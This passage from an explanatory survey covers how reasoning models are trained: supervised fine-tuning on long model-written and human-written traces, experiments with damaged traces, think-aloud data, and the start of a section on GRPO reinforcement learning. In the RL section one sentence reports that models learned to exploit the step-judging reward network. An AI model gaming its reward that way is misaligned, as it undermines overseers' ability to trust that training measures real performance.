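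A forced "Wait" can trigger a useful check, but a model that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones may then abandon a right answer.

### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues damaged reasoning traces in different ways and trained a new student model on each version to find out what students learn from them. They started with 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another Alibaba reasoning model, and measured each student's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

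| Traces used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces, undamaged | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
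| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

They conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. The results for shuffled steps support the claim about structure. The student trained on them wrote long responses full of the right phrases, but over 92% of the responses began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The loss would lead one to expect this, because when steps come in random order, the preceding text is little help in predicting when a check is due, so the student learns that a check can come anywhere.

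The second half is too strong. A trace with a wrong final answer may still consist mostly of correct steps. The digit experiment also preserves more information than it seems to. If 70% of digits are replaced by random ones, the original digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the other 70%), while each of the nine wrong digits appears 7% of the time. A student can still learn that the right digit is the most likely one, at least where the damaged text before it allows this. When all digits are random, each appears 10% of the time and the student can't learn which is right, which may be why accuracy collapses so suddenly.

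### From thousands of traces to a million

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 samples produced with the R1 model, without using RL on them. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-AI found that this worked better than applying RL directly. Differences of a few points between papers mean little, because scores for the same model vary widely. The fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters has a reported score of 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, but Muennighoff and colleagues also list it at 58.3% in a later table, and Wu measured 77.8%.

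Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a training set, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as the student. Their project and a predecessor released four sets in turn, and the 2024 AIME scores of the resulting models rose each time:

| Traces | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% |
| 1 million | 60.7% |
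| 1.2 million | 69.0% |

Besides the change in size, the later sets had better questions and the last had a different teacher. On the 2025 AIME, which was not used to design the set, the final model scored 53.3%, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

Unexpectedly, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on the benchmarks itself. Removing traces with wrong answers brought no significant gain, which agrees with the damage experiments. Sampling up to 16 traces per question was a good way to enlarge the training set.

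### Does SFT elicit an ability or teach one?

These results may mean that SFT elicits an ability the model already has. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the trillions of tokens used for pretraining contain a great deal of reasoning, and that their thousand examples merely activate the ability learned from it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which restates the s1 work, describes the ability as "latent in pretrained weights". Ye and colleagues generalize this, hypothesizing that the number of examples needed depends on how much knowledge the model already has and how well the examples show how to use it. Alternatively, SFT may teach the student to do something it could not do before.

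The two readings predict different things:

| | If SFT elicits | If SFT teaches |
|---|---|---|
| More traces | Gains soon level off | Gains continue |
| Errors in the traces | Do little harm | Do real harm |
| Same traces, different student | Results depend heavily on pretraining | Results depend more on the traces |
| Problems solved afterwards | Those the original model could solve in enough attempts | Some the original model never solves |

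Results with 32-billion-parameter models mostly support the elicitation view. Training on about a thousand traces produced large gains, using the full 59,000 added little, and traces with wrong answers did little harm. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size that had seen less mathematics and code in pretraining. With the same 817 examples, it reached only 10.0% on the AIME. This shows that pretraining matters, but the older model might have lacked mathematical knowledge, reasoning skill, or both. Du and colleagues obtained long chains with only 20 examples, in an experiment described in the next section.

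Li, Cao and colleagues came closest to testing the last row. They measured the pass@k of several original models, for k up to 128. A single chain from a model fine-tuned on long traces did about as well as 2 to 16 attempts by the original model. Models that gained little from extra attempts, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, also gained little from fine-tuning. This looks like elicitation. Fine-tuning may not save text, since the fine-tuned model wrote about seven times as much per answer on the same benchmark, but it removes the need to pick the right answer out of up to 16 attempts.

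The idea that fine-tuning elicits existing ability explains results from smaller models less well. The first of Guha and colleagues' scores comes from the same public set of 17,000 traces that Li, Cao and colleagues used. After training on these traces, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 56.7% on the AIME and one with 7 billion scored 14.3%. The smaller model needed about a million traces to reach a similar level to the larger one. Elicitation could still explain this if a weaker model needs more examples before its ability shows, but an explanation that allows any number of examples no longer predicts much.

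SFT most plausibly both teaches new reasoning steps and gets the student to combine steps it already knows, in proportions that depend on the student. A large model with plenty of mathematics in its pretraining can already do most of the individual steps, and a small set of traces gets it to string them together, check them and keep going. A smaller model also has to learn more of the steps themselves. These experiments don't show whether SFT lets a student solve problems that the original model would never solve, because the original models were still solving more problems with more attempts when sampling stopped at 128.

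### Small models that write more and do worse

Training on long traces makes some student models less accurate. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on sets of 8,000 to 220,000 correct traces from DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 traces, accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell in every model family. Google's Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy. Even the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, dropped from 50% to 45% accuracy.

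More data reversed the damage in most cases. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting point after 16,000 traces and reached 66% after 32,000. Its responses became shorter as it improved. Two of the smallest models were still below their starting points after all 220,000 traces, with Qwen2.5-0.5B falling from 14% to 11% and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

Luo and colleagues think that student models copy the style of a long trace before they can do the reasoning in it. In the Qwen models, the share of responses containing some reflection rose from under 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 traces. In the two sizes they examined most closely, those responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. To test whether the extra length did harm, they created arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, which need no clever strategy. Training on 8,000 traces lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy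 on these problems by 30% and lengthened its average response from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Its chains repeated "wait" and restated the same equations many times, but still contained arithmetic mistakes that carried over into later steps.

One would expect this pattern from the teacher-forcing mismatch, in which a student has to continue from errors its teacher didn't make. Luo and colleagues did not test that explanation directly. They also capped responses at 16,384 tokens, so some of the lost accuracy may come from chains that were cut off. Distilled students can also get stuck in loops, which a later section covers.

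It is less clear why 8,000 traces hurt a model with 14 billion parameters when 817 helped one with 32 billion. The larger model's size may have helped, or the careful selection of its examples. Smaller models can also improve, though. Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 17,000 traces, and seven improved noticeably, including some with 7 billion parameters.

### When a lower loss gives a worse student

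A natural way to choose a teacher would be to pick the one whose traces the student can predict best. Li, Xi and colleagues found that this can give the wrong answer. They had DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, write traces for the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems, and kept only traces with correct answers. They then fine-tuned four models on each set. The average loss per token settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek-R1 traces and at about 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces. But the students of gpt-oss did better on average over five mathematics benchmarks:

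| Student | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces | Trained on gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Neither longer training nor more room for the students' answers closed the gap.

The lower loss is mostly an effect of averaging. Tokens that move the reasoning to a new step have about the same loss in both sets, but the DeepSeek-R1 traces have more routine tokens between them, and these are easy to predict, so they lower the average. For example, if one token in six has a loss of 1.5 and the rest have zero loss, the average is 0.25. If two in five tokens have that loss, the average is 0.6.

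To explain the difference in accuracy, Li, Xi and colleagues used another language model to label each step of the traces. In the DeepSeek-R1 traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% continued the current one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% in the gpt-oss traces. DeepSeek-R1 followed one proposal immediately with another 53% of the time, and gpt-oss did so 34% of the time. Students learned the same patterns, and those trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces sometimes proposed ideas they had already tried and dropped.

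Two further experiments support this account. Deleting a random 10% of steps harmed the gpt-oss traces more than the DeepSeek-R1 traces, where many steps lead nowhere. When Li, Xi and colleagues removed the DeepSeek-R1 traces with the most branching, students improved by up to 3.6 points on average. Removing the longest traces instead made students worse, so length was not the problem.

Branching seems to be only part of the explanation, because the best filtered set brought Qwen3-8B to 59.6%, which closes only about two-fifths of the gap to its gpt-oss counterpart. It is also unclear how far the lesson extends beyond SFT, since a teacher may need to try many ideas to solve hard problems, even if a weaker student gets lost imitating it.

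### Leaving out the middle of a trace

If many steps in a reasoning trace lead nowhere, a student model may not need to train on all of them. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) cut the middle out of each trace, which removed about 20% of all tokens, and trained on the beginning and end. They compared this with training on whole traces, on beginnings only and on ends only, using average accuracy across AIME, GPQA and a set of competition problems.

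| Student and traces | Whole trace | Beginning only | End only | Beginning and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1.1 | 73.5% | 73.7% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 100,000 from OpenThoughts | 65.8% | 62.2% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 100,000 from OpenThoughts | 59.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% | 60.0% |

The gains over training on whole traces are only one or two points, and part of each average comes from an exam with 30 problems, so it is safer to conclude only that leaving out the middle does no harm.

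Hwang and colleagues argue that the middle of a reasoning trace is largely redundant, because a model writing its final answer attends mostly to the beginning and end. They also replaced parts of a trace with text from a model that had not been trained on such traces, then measured how well the original answer could still be predicted. Replacing the middle lowered perplexity slightly, from 1.54 to 1.52, while replacing the beginning or end raised it slightly. But these tests use traces in which the teacher model has already found the answer. The middle often contains the teacher's search for that answer, and a student model has to do its own search when it faces a new problem.

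The method of shortening traces also affects the student's score. When Hwang and colleagues kept a random selection of steps from the s1.1 traces, the 32-billion-parameter student averaged 70.9%, below its score with whole traces. When another language model condensed the traces, the average fell to 60.1%. Removing one block from the middle leaves a single gap, and the steps on either side of it still follow from one another.

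## Human-written traces compared with model-written traces

Apart from some solutions in LIMO, models wrote almost every trace in the experiments above. The common description of reasoning models as "fine-tuned on human reasoning traces" therefore fits these experiments poorly. This also raises the question of whether human traces would have worked as well.

### Four things called human reasoning data

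The most common kind of human reasoning data is the finished solution, which a person writes for a reader after solving the problem. GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) contain solutions of this kind. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) count 7,473 human-written training solutions in GSM8K and 7,500 in MATH.

A recording of someone thinking aloud keeps the false starts, because the person speaks while still looking for the answer. In PRM800K, people graded the individual steps of model-written solutions to maths problems. People can also edit a model's trace, for example by correcting a step or cutting a digression, but most of the wording remains the model's.

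A student model trained on the text of PRM800K, or on edited traces, would mostly imitate another model. Finished solutions and recordings are in a person's own words, but only recordings keep the reasoning in its original order.

### What a finished solution leaves out

Suppose the problem is to find every positive whole number n for which n⁴ + 4 is prime. A finished solution can be very short:

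$$n^4 + 4 = (n^2 + 2)^2 - (2n)^2 = (n^2 - 2n + 2)(n^2 + 2n + 2)$$

The smaller factor equals (n − 1)² + 1, which is 1 only when n = 1. For any larger n, both factors are greater than 1, so the only prime is 5, at n = 1.

Someone who doesn't know this factorisation might find it as follows:

1. n = 1 gives 5, which is prime. Every even n gives an even number, so only odd n are left.
2. n = 3 gives 85 and n = 7 gives 2,405, and both end in 5. The fourth power of an odd number ends in 1 unless the number is a multiple of 5, so adding 4 gives a multiple of 5.
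3. That leaves n = 5, 15, 25 and so on, and the argument about last digits is no use for these.
4. n = 5 gives 629, which is 17 × 37. These are 4² + 1 and 6² + 1.
5. Back to 85, which is 5 × 17, or (2² + 1)(4² + 1). It's the same pattern. Multiplying out ((n − 1)² + 1)((n + 1)² + 1) does give n⁴ + 4.

The finished solution omits the last digits, which turned out not to matter, and starts with the factorisation, which came last. Nothing in the problem makes (n² + 2)² likely to come next. SFT on this solution makes the formula more probable after this question, but for a new question the student would need the habit of trying small cases and looking for patterns, which the solution does not show.

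Finished solutions also skip steps that a reader can fill in. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) call these omissions didactic shortcuts and give the example "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain". A person can do that algebra on paper or in their head, but a model may need to write it into the token stream.

### Fifty problems solved by people and by QwQ

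*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin et al., 2025) compared human and model traces of the same 50 problems. The problems came from an online forum for competition mathematics and were roughly between AIME and national olympiad level. One asks for all whole-number solutions of x² + 2y² = z². QwQ-32B-Preview attempted each problem 512 times, and the NVIDIA-led team kept one correct trace per problem, averaging about 3,400 tokens. The human solutions were written by volunteers who had once competed in mathematics and were by then students, professors or engineers.

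The human solutions went through four versions:

- For version 1, the team asked for the whole thought process in great detail and told the volunteers not to copy the style of models such as DeepSeek-R1.
- Version 2 had marked phases, with headings such as "But wait..." for an obstacle and "Let's try another approach".
- Version 3 added a phase for special cases or a much simpler problem, which the team calls "going back to the first grade".
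- Version 4 put the steps in an order in which someone might have discovered them. The team had noticed that QwQ might find that angles A and B are equal, then B and C, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral, while people often stated the conclusion first.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, on each set. They tested the resulting models on 256 problems from the AIME and another American competition, HMMT, sampling 64 chains per problem. They compared them with Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger mathematics model that does not write long chains.

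| Model and data | Traces | Pass@1 | Maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ traces | 20 | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ traces | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human version 1 | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human version 2 | 50 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human version 3 | 50 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human version 4 | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, version 4 edited by a model | 50 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
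| Qwen2.5-32B, version 4 edited by a model with examples | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no training, 20 QwQ traces in the prompt | – | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | – | 11.7% | 16.1% |

None of the rewriting helped, and version 1 scored highest of the four. After fine-tuning on human traces, the model performed about as well as it had with no training and a few QwQ traces in its prompt. The models fine-tuned on human traces trailed the 72-billion-parameter model by less under majority voting, so they could often find the right answer but rarely did so in a given attempt.

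Imitations of a long chain also fell short when an ordinary model wrote them, and the only traces that worked came from a model that already reasoned in long chains. Du and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, to solve the problems in an exploratory style with doubts and corrections. Fine-tuning on thousands of its correct solutions gave only about 12%. Fine-tuning on solutions to which the same model had added checks, or a wrong attempt followed by a correction, gave between 11.1% and 12.4%.

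The choice of training settings may exaggerate the gap. Du and colleagues tried several settings on the 50 QwQ traces and used the best for every other set of traces. The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The QwQ traces gave 19.3% at the chosen rate, 6.5% at a rate ten times higher and 8.5% at a rate ten times lower. Human traces might do best with different settings, but the paper reports no search for them.

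The successful recipe also depended on the base model. When trained on the same QwQ traces, Qwen2.5-7B scored below the 72-billion-parameter model and Qwen2.5-14B scored only slightly above it. All the comparisons with human traces therefore used a single base model.

### Errors, keywords and length

Du and colleagues then varied the QwQ traces, always training on 50 of them.

| QwQ traces used | Pass@1 | Maj@64 |
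|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as above | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Wrong answers | 21.2% | 33.6% |
| Ten most frequent phrases such as "but wait" removed | 18.7% | 33.2% |
| Only easy problems | 21.2% | 31.6% |
| Only hard problems | 19.4% | 35.9% |
| Ten problems with five traces each | 21.2% | 33.2% |
| Average length about 2,400 tokens | 19.7% | 27.0% |
| Average length about 4,000 tokens | 21.8% | 34.0% |
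| Average length about 6,000 tokens | 23.3% | 34.8% |
| Average length about 7,900 tokens | 22.3% | 37.1% |

These results rule out some explanations for the gap. The human solutions were correct, and correctness made no visible difference among the QwQ traces. Phrases like "but wait" don't explain the gap, since removing them from the QwQ traces lowered the score by less than a point and adding them to the human ones didn't raise it. Li, Cao and colleagues also found only a small loss when they removed such words. Length doesn't explain it, since the human versions averaged 2,700 to 3,200 tokens and QwQ traces shorter than that still gave a score of 19.7%.

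Du and colleagues conclude that the consistent structure of QwQ's traces is what matters. They didn't measure structure, however, so "consistent structure" is more of a label for whatever explanation remains after the others are ruled out.

### Short solutions from people and models

Fine-tuning on human solutions also works less well than fine-tuning on model-written ones when the goal is not to teach long chains. Chandra and colleagues took the human solutions in GSM8K, MATH and MBPP (a set of about a thousand short programming tasks). They had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, write 64 solutions to each problem, and sorted these by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on human solutions, on model solutions with right answers, and on model solutions with wrong answers.

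| Student and benchmark | Human | Model, right answers | Model, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28% | 47% | 45% |

Students trained on human solutions scored lowest in every row. The table shows each student's best score at any point in training, which inflates all three columns. The GSM8K sets contained only 594 solutions each. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved little on GSM8K and MATH with any of the training data, probably because it already solved 69% and 53% of those problems before fine-tuning.

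The final answer is a poor guide to the quality of a solution. The team read ten Gemma solutions with wrong answers and found that six had only minor problems. Of ten with right answers, four had fundamental flaws. One of those four counted the ways to choose four courses by adding three overlapping cases, 3 + 3 + 3, and the double counting happened to give the correct total of 9.

Student models do need some correct reasoning in their training data. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write thoroughly bad solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B scored 8% on MATH after training on these solutions and 18% after training on a mixture of one quarter bad solutions and three quarters correct ones. Training on the human solutions gave about the same accuracy as the mixture.

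They also had the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B from 17% to 20% on MATH and Gemma-2-9B from 30% to 37%, higher than training on any other set. On MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 28% to 46%. The mathematical content of both the original and the paraphrased solutions came from people, so much of the problem must lie in how people had written it.

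### Reconstruction after the fact

People who write up a solution already know the answer, which may make their traces less useful for teaching a model to search. Model-written traces can have the same problem when the model has seen a solution. When Mendes and colleagues showed Qwen3 an expert's solution and asked it to write its own, it corrected itself less than usual and often referred to the solution it was supposed to ignore.

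A student model can pick up this lack of correction. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), Kimi K3 wrote 40,000 traces for chemistry problems while it could see the recorded product of each reaction. Only 10.6% of the traces contained any backtracking. The student, Qwen3-8B, backtracked in every trace before training, and its rate fell from about 12 times per thousand tokens to about 0.3 after training. The prompt also asked Kimi K3 for a concise trace under fixed headings, so seeing the answer may not be the only cause of the low rate of backtracking.

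Du and colleagues' version 4 was meant to undo the reconstruction, and it didn't help. But rearranging a finished solution into a plausible order of discovery is still reconstruction, and it cannot bring back ideas the writer tried and forgot.

Mendes and colleagues found a way to train successfully on reconstructed traces. They took 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts and collected human solutions from a community wiki. Fine-tuning directly on these solutions made the model better at the 417 problems but worse at new ones. They therefore had a copy of the model write a detailed version of each solution in its own words, filling in the missing steps.

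The detailed versions could contain invalid steps, because a model given the next result may force its derivation to reach it. To counter this, Mendes and colleagues used two frozen copies of the model during training. One received the full human solution. The other received only a list of the solution's intermediate results, which made it likely to jump from one result to the next. Training moved the student model's probabilities towards those of the first copy and away from those of the second.

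The resulting model did better than the original on three mathematics benchmarks, especially when it had many attempts, with pass@128 rising by up to 31%. This improvement required the human solutions. When the model saw only the final answer and had to invent the reasoning, training on that reasoning made it worse.

Qwen3, a reasoning model, was trained on traces written with a more careful method, using 669 olympiad proofs by an experienced coach. Qwen3 proposed each token without seeing the proof, and a copy of the model that could see the proof replaced the token only if the copy assigned it too low a probability. This kept more of Qwen3's usual self-correction. After training, Qwen3 matched its original pass@128 with about half as many tokens.

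Hindsight therefore seems to damage a trace, but the damage can be repaired. Hindsight can't be the whole reason human solutions do badly, because these rewritten traces also depended on knowing the solution.

### Many writers, many styles

Du and colleagues suspect that inconsistent style was part of the trouble. Several people wrote the 50 solutions, each in their own style, while QwQ's style hardly varies. They note that pass@1 rose from 4.5% to 7.8% or 10.0% after a model edited the solutions. But the editing also shortened the solutions, in one case from about 3,200 tokens to 1,400, and made them more like a Qwen model's own writing, and any of these changes could have helped.

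A larger experiment suggests that mixed styles do little harm by themselves. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 reasoning models (the teachers) write traces for the same 5,000 problems, then fine-tuned five student models on each teacher's traces. They also built mixed sets by picking each problem's trace at random from all the teachers. Qwen3-14B averaged 70.2% accuracy on four benchmarks when trained on the mixed set, compared with an average of 71.5% across the single-teacher sets. For the other four students, mixing lowered accuracy by a percentage point or less.

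With only 50 traces, variety might still be a bigger problem than with 5,000. Having one person write all 50 solutions would test this.

### Distance from the student's own text

Chandra and colleagues prefer another explanation, that human text is too different from what the student would write. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's average loss was 0.86 on the human solutions to MATH and about 0.57 on those written by Gemma-2-27B-IT. Training changes a model most on tokens to which it assigns low probability, so much of a student's training on human text goes to learning unfamiliar wording and notation.

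Their own results show that closeness isn't enough. The thoroughly bad solutions had a starting loss of 0.59, almost as low as the correct ones, yet training on them gave half the accuracy of training on human solutions. Closeness also doesn't seem to explain why the paraphrases gave Gemma-2-9B a gain of seven points, since they lowered perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87.

In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They compared its own correct solutions with three other sets of solutions to the same problems, about 34,000 in all. Their main results come from dynamic fine-tuning, a variant of SFT that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token.

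| Solutions used for training | Perplexity | Dynamic fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 1.52 | 37.1% | 22.7% |
| The student's own, refined by GPT-5.2 | 1.85 | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| From the original dataset | 1.89 | 31.3% | 16.7% |
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 30.0% | 23.3% |

Under dynamic fine-tuning, accuracy fell steadily as perplexity rose. But this method favours familiar text by design, since a token with a probability of 0.05 counts for a twentieth of its normal loss. Under ordinary SFT, training on GPT-5.2's solutions, which were the least familiar, gave the highest accuracy by a small margin.

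The better evidence comes from another set of the student's solutions, which a larger Qwen model corrected while keeping their style. Training on this set with dynamic fine-tuning gave 39.1%, more than training on the uncorrected solutions. When GPT-5.2 made the corrections in the same way, the result was 38.2%, four points higher than with its ordinary refinements. Corrections from a stronger model helped as long as they kept the student's style.

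Yang and colleagues checked how well familiarity predicts results across combinations of teacher and student. A student's average loss on a teacher's traces had a rank correlation of only 0.49 with the student's accuracy after training, where 1 would mean that the loss predicted the order of the teachers perfectly. Students had little to learn from very familiar traces and found it hard to learn from very unfamiliar ones.

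A better predictor also uses each token's rank, its place in the student's list of possible next tokens ordered by probability. Yang and colleagues divide the total rank of the tokens in a trace by their total loss, and lower values are better. Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.05, so the loss is 3.0. If "Wait" is second on the list, its ratio is 2 ÷ 3.0, or about 0.7. If it is twelfth, the ratio is 4. In the first case, the student was unlikely to write "Wait", but it was already one of the student's main options. Across whole sets of traces, the ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.86.

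That may be what the volunteers' solutions lacked compared with QwQ's traces, though neither team measured the ratio on human text. It would also fit the idea that SFT elicits behaviors a base model is already capable of.

The amount of data probably matters too. Yang and colleagues found gpt-oss-120b a much worse teacher than DeepSeek-R1, while Li, Xi and colleagues, in the experiment described earlier, found it a better one. The two studies used different versions of DeepSeek-R1, but one also used 5,000 problems and the other about 500,000. A student may need many examples to adapt to an unfamiliar style before it can benefit from the reasoning. If so, 50 human solutions were probably too few.

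### Traces from the student's own family

If familiarity helps, a teacher from the student's own model family should have an advantage. *Hint Tuning* (2026) supports this, reporting that a model's own traces were better training data for it than traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) took 5,000 examples of programming work by a strong model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and replaced the reasoning but kept the answers. A Qwen model wrote the new reasoning in the style of Qwen models, leading to each of Fable's answers. Qwen3.5-9B-Base scored 68.3% on one programming benchmark when trained with the new reasoning and 64.6% when trained with Fable's own. On another benchmark, it scored 59.5% and 52.4%, respectively.

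The new reasoning was reconstructed from a known answer, so this is more evidence that hindsight needn't ruin a trace. But Wang trained each student only once, and the score of the student trained on Fable's reasoning swung between 34% and 66% on the first benchmark during training, so a four-point difference is hard to interpret. The paper also promotes a service that supplies such traces.

A teacher's model family alone is a poor guide to how well a student will learn from its traces. In the same experiments, a student trained on the reasoning and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger Qwen model, scored only 47.0% and 24.6%. Yang and colleagues found no simple rule based on family or size. Their Llama student reached 23.7% with a teacher derived from Llama, and did better with five teachers from other families. The s1 experiment also supports this, since a thousand traces from Google's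 Gemini were enough to turn a Qwen model into a reasoning model.

### Recordings of people thinking aloud

Du and colleagues remain optimistic that even a small number of carefully curated human traces could work. They have published all four versions of their solutions and plan to make the style and reasoning patterns more consistent. DeepSeek-AI, however, argues that human traces limit performance, a claim discussed in the next section.

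The experiments so far can't settle this. They cover a few families of base models and mostly mathematics, and the only long human traces they use are the 50 from Du and colleagues. People also wrote all the human text for a reader, so the experiments don't test traces of people thinking as they work.

Psychologists have begun to collect such traces in larger numbers. For *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model turned each transcript into a map of the combinations the person had tried. The team kept 4,947 attempts, about a hundred times the number of solutions Du and colleagues had. People who failed had usually tried more combinations than people who succeeded. Only 9% of attempts included a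 subgoal, such as looking for a way to make 12.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared 1,346 human think-aloud traces with 192,000 traces from 18 models. When people were heading for a wrong answer, their reasoning became incoherent and they commented more on what they did and didn't know. Models' traces stayed highly coherent even when they were wrong. If a student model could learn the human pattern, its errors might be easier to detect from its chains of thought.

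Researchers also use think-aloud data in other ways. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used recordings to improve models of how people make risky choices. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud: Overly Coherent, Verbose, and Confident* (2026) compares learners' spoken reasoning with a language model's attempts to continue it. None of these four projects fine-tuned a reasoning model on its recordings.

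Training on transcripts of people thinking aloud would bring new difficulties. Wurgaft and colleagues' software prompted people to speak when they were silent for too long, yet the team had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the transcript contained nothing relevant to the game. Talking also increased the average time per problem from 118 seconds to 125. Even a good recording leaves out steps the speaker worked out silently, so a student model would have to learn from a text without them.

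## Reinforcement learning and the long chains of dedicated reasoning models

With reinforcement learning (RL), developers only have to supply problems and a way to check the answers, so they don't have to choose between human and model traces.

### Scoring a group of chains

DeepSeek-AI trained its reasoning models with a method named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-R1* describes in full. The model writes a group of G chains for the same problem, and a program gives each chain a reward r, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each chain then gets an *advantage*, which compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

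$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four chains and one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct chain has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong chain has −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct chain would get only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a correct chain gets a larger advantage when correct chains are rarer. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

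Training raises the probability of the tokens in chains with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. This is close to SFT on the model's own text, with each chain weighted by its advantage. All tokens in a chain share one advantage, so the signal is crude. In the earlier example about primes, a chain that wrote "So there are four" and then corrected itself would get a positive advantage, and training would reinforce the mistake along with the check. But the chains that stopped at "four" get a negative advantage, which lowers the probability of the same words. Over many chains, training makes the check more likely without reinforcing the mistake.

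The full objective, which training maximises, also limits how far the model can move:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

Here ρ is the chain's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. Clipping removes the gain from pushing this ratio past a set limit. The last term penalises distance from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek-AI replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

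An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from an unfinished chain. DeepSeek-AI considers this especially hard for long chains, because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the group's average reward instead.

For reasoning problems, DeepSeek-AI rewarded only a correct answer and the required format. A program compared mathematical answers with an answer key and ran computer code against tests. DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of the training set because they are hard to check this way. It also tried rewarding individual steps, but steps were hard to define and hard to judge, and models learned to exploit the network that judged them. Tree search during training failed too, partly because a text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves.

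### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

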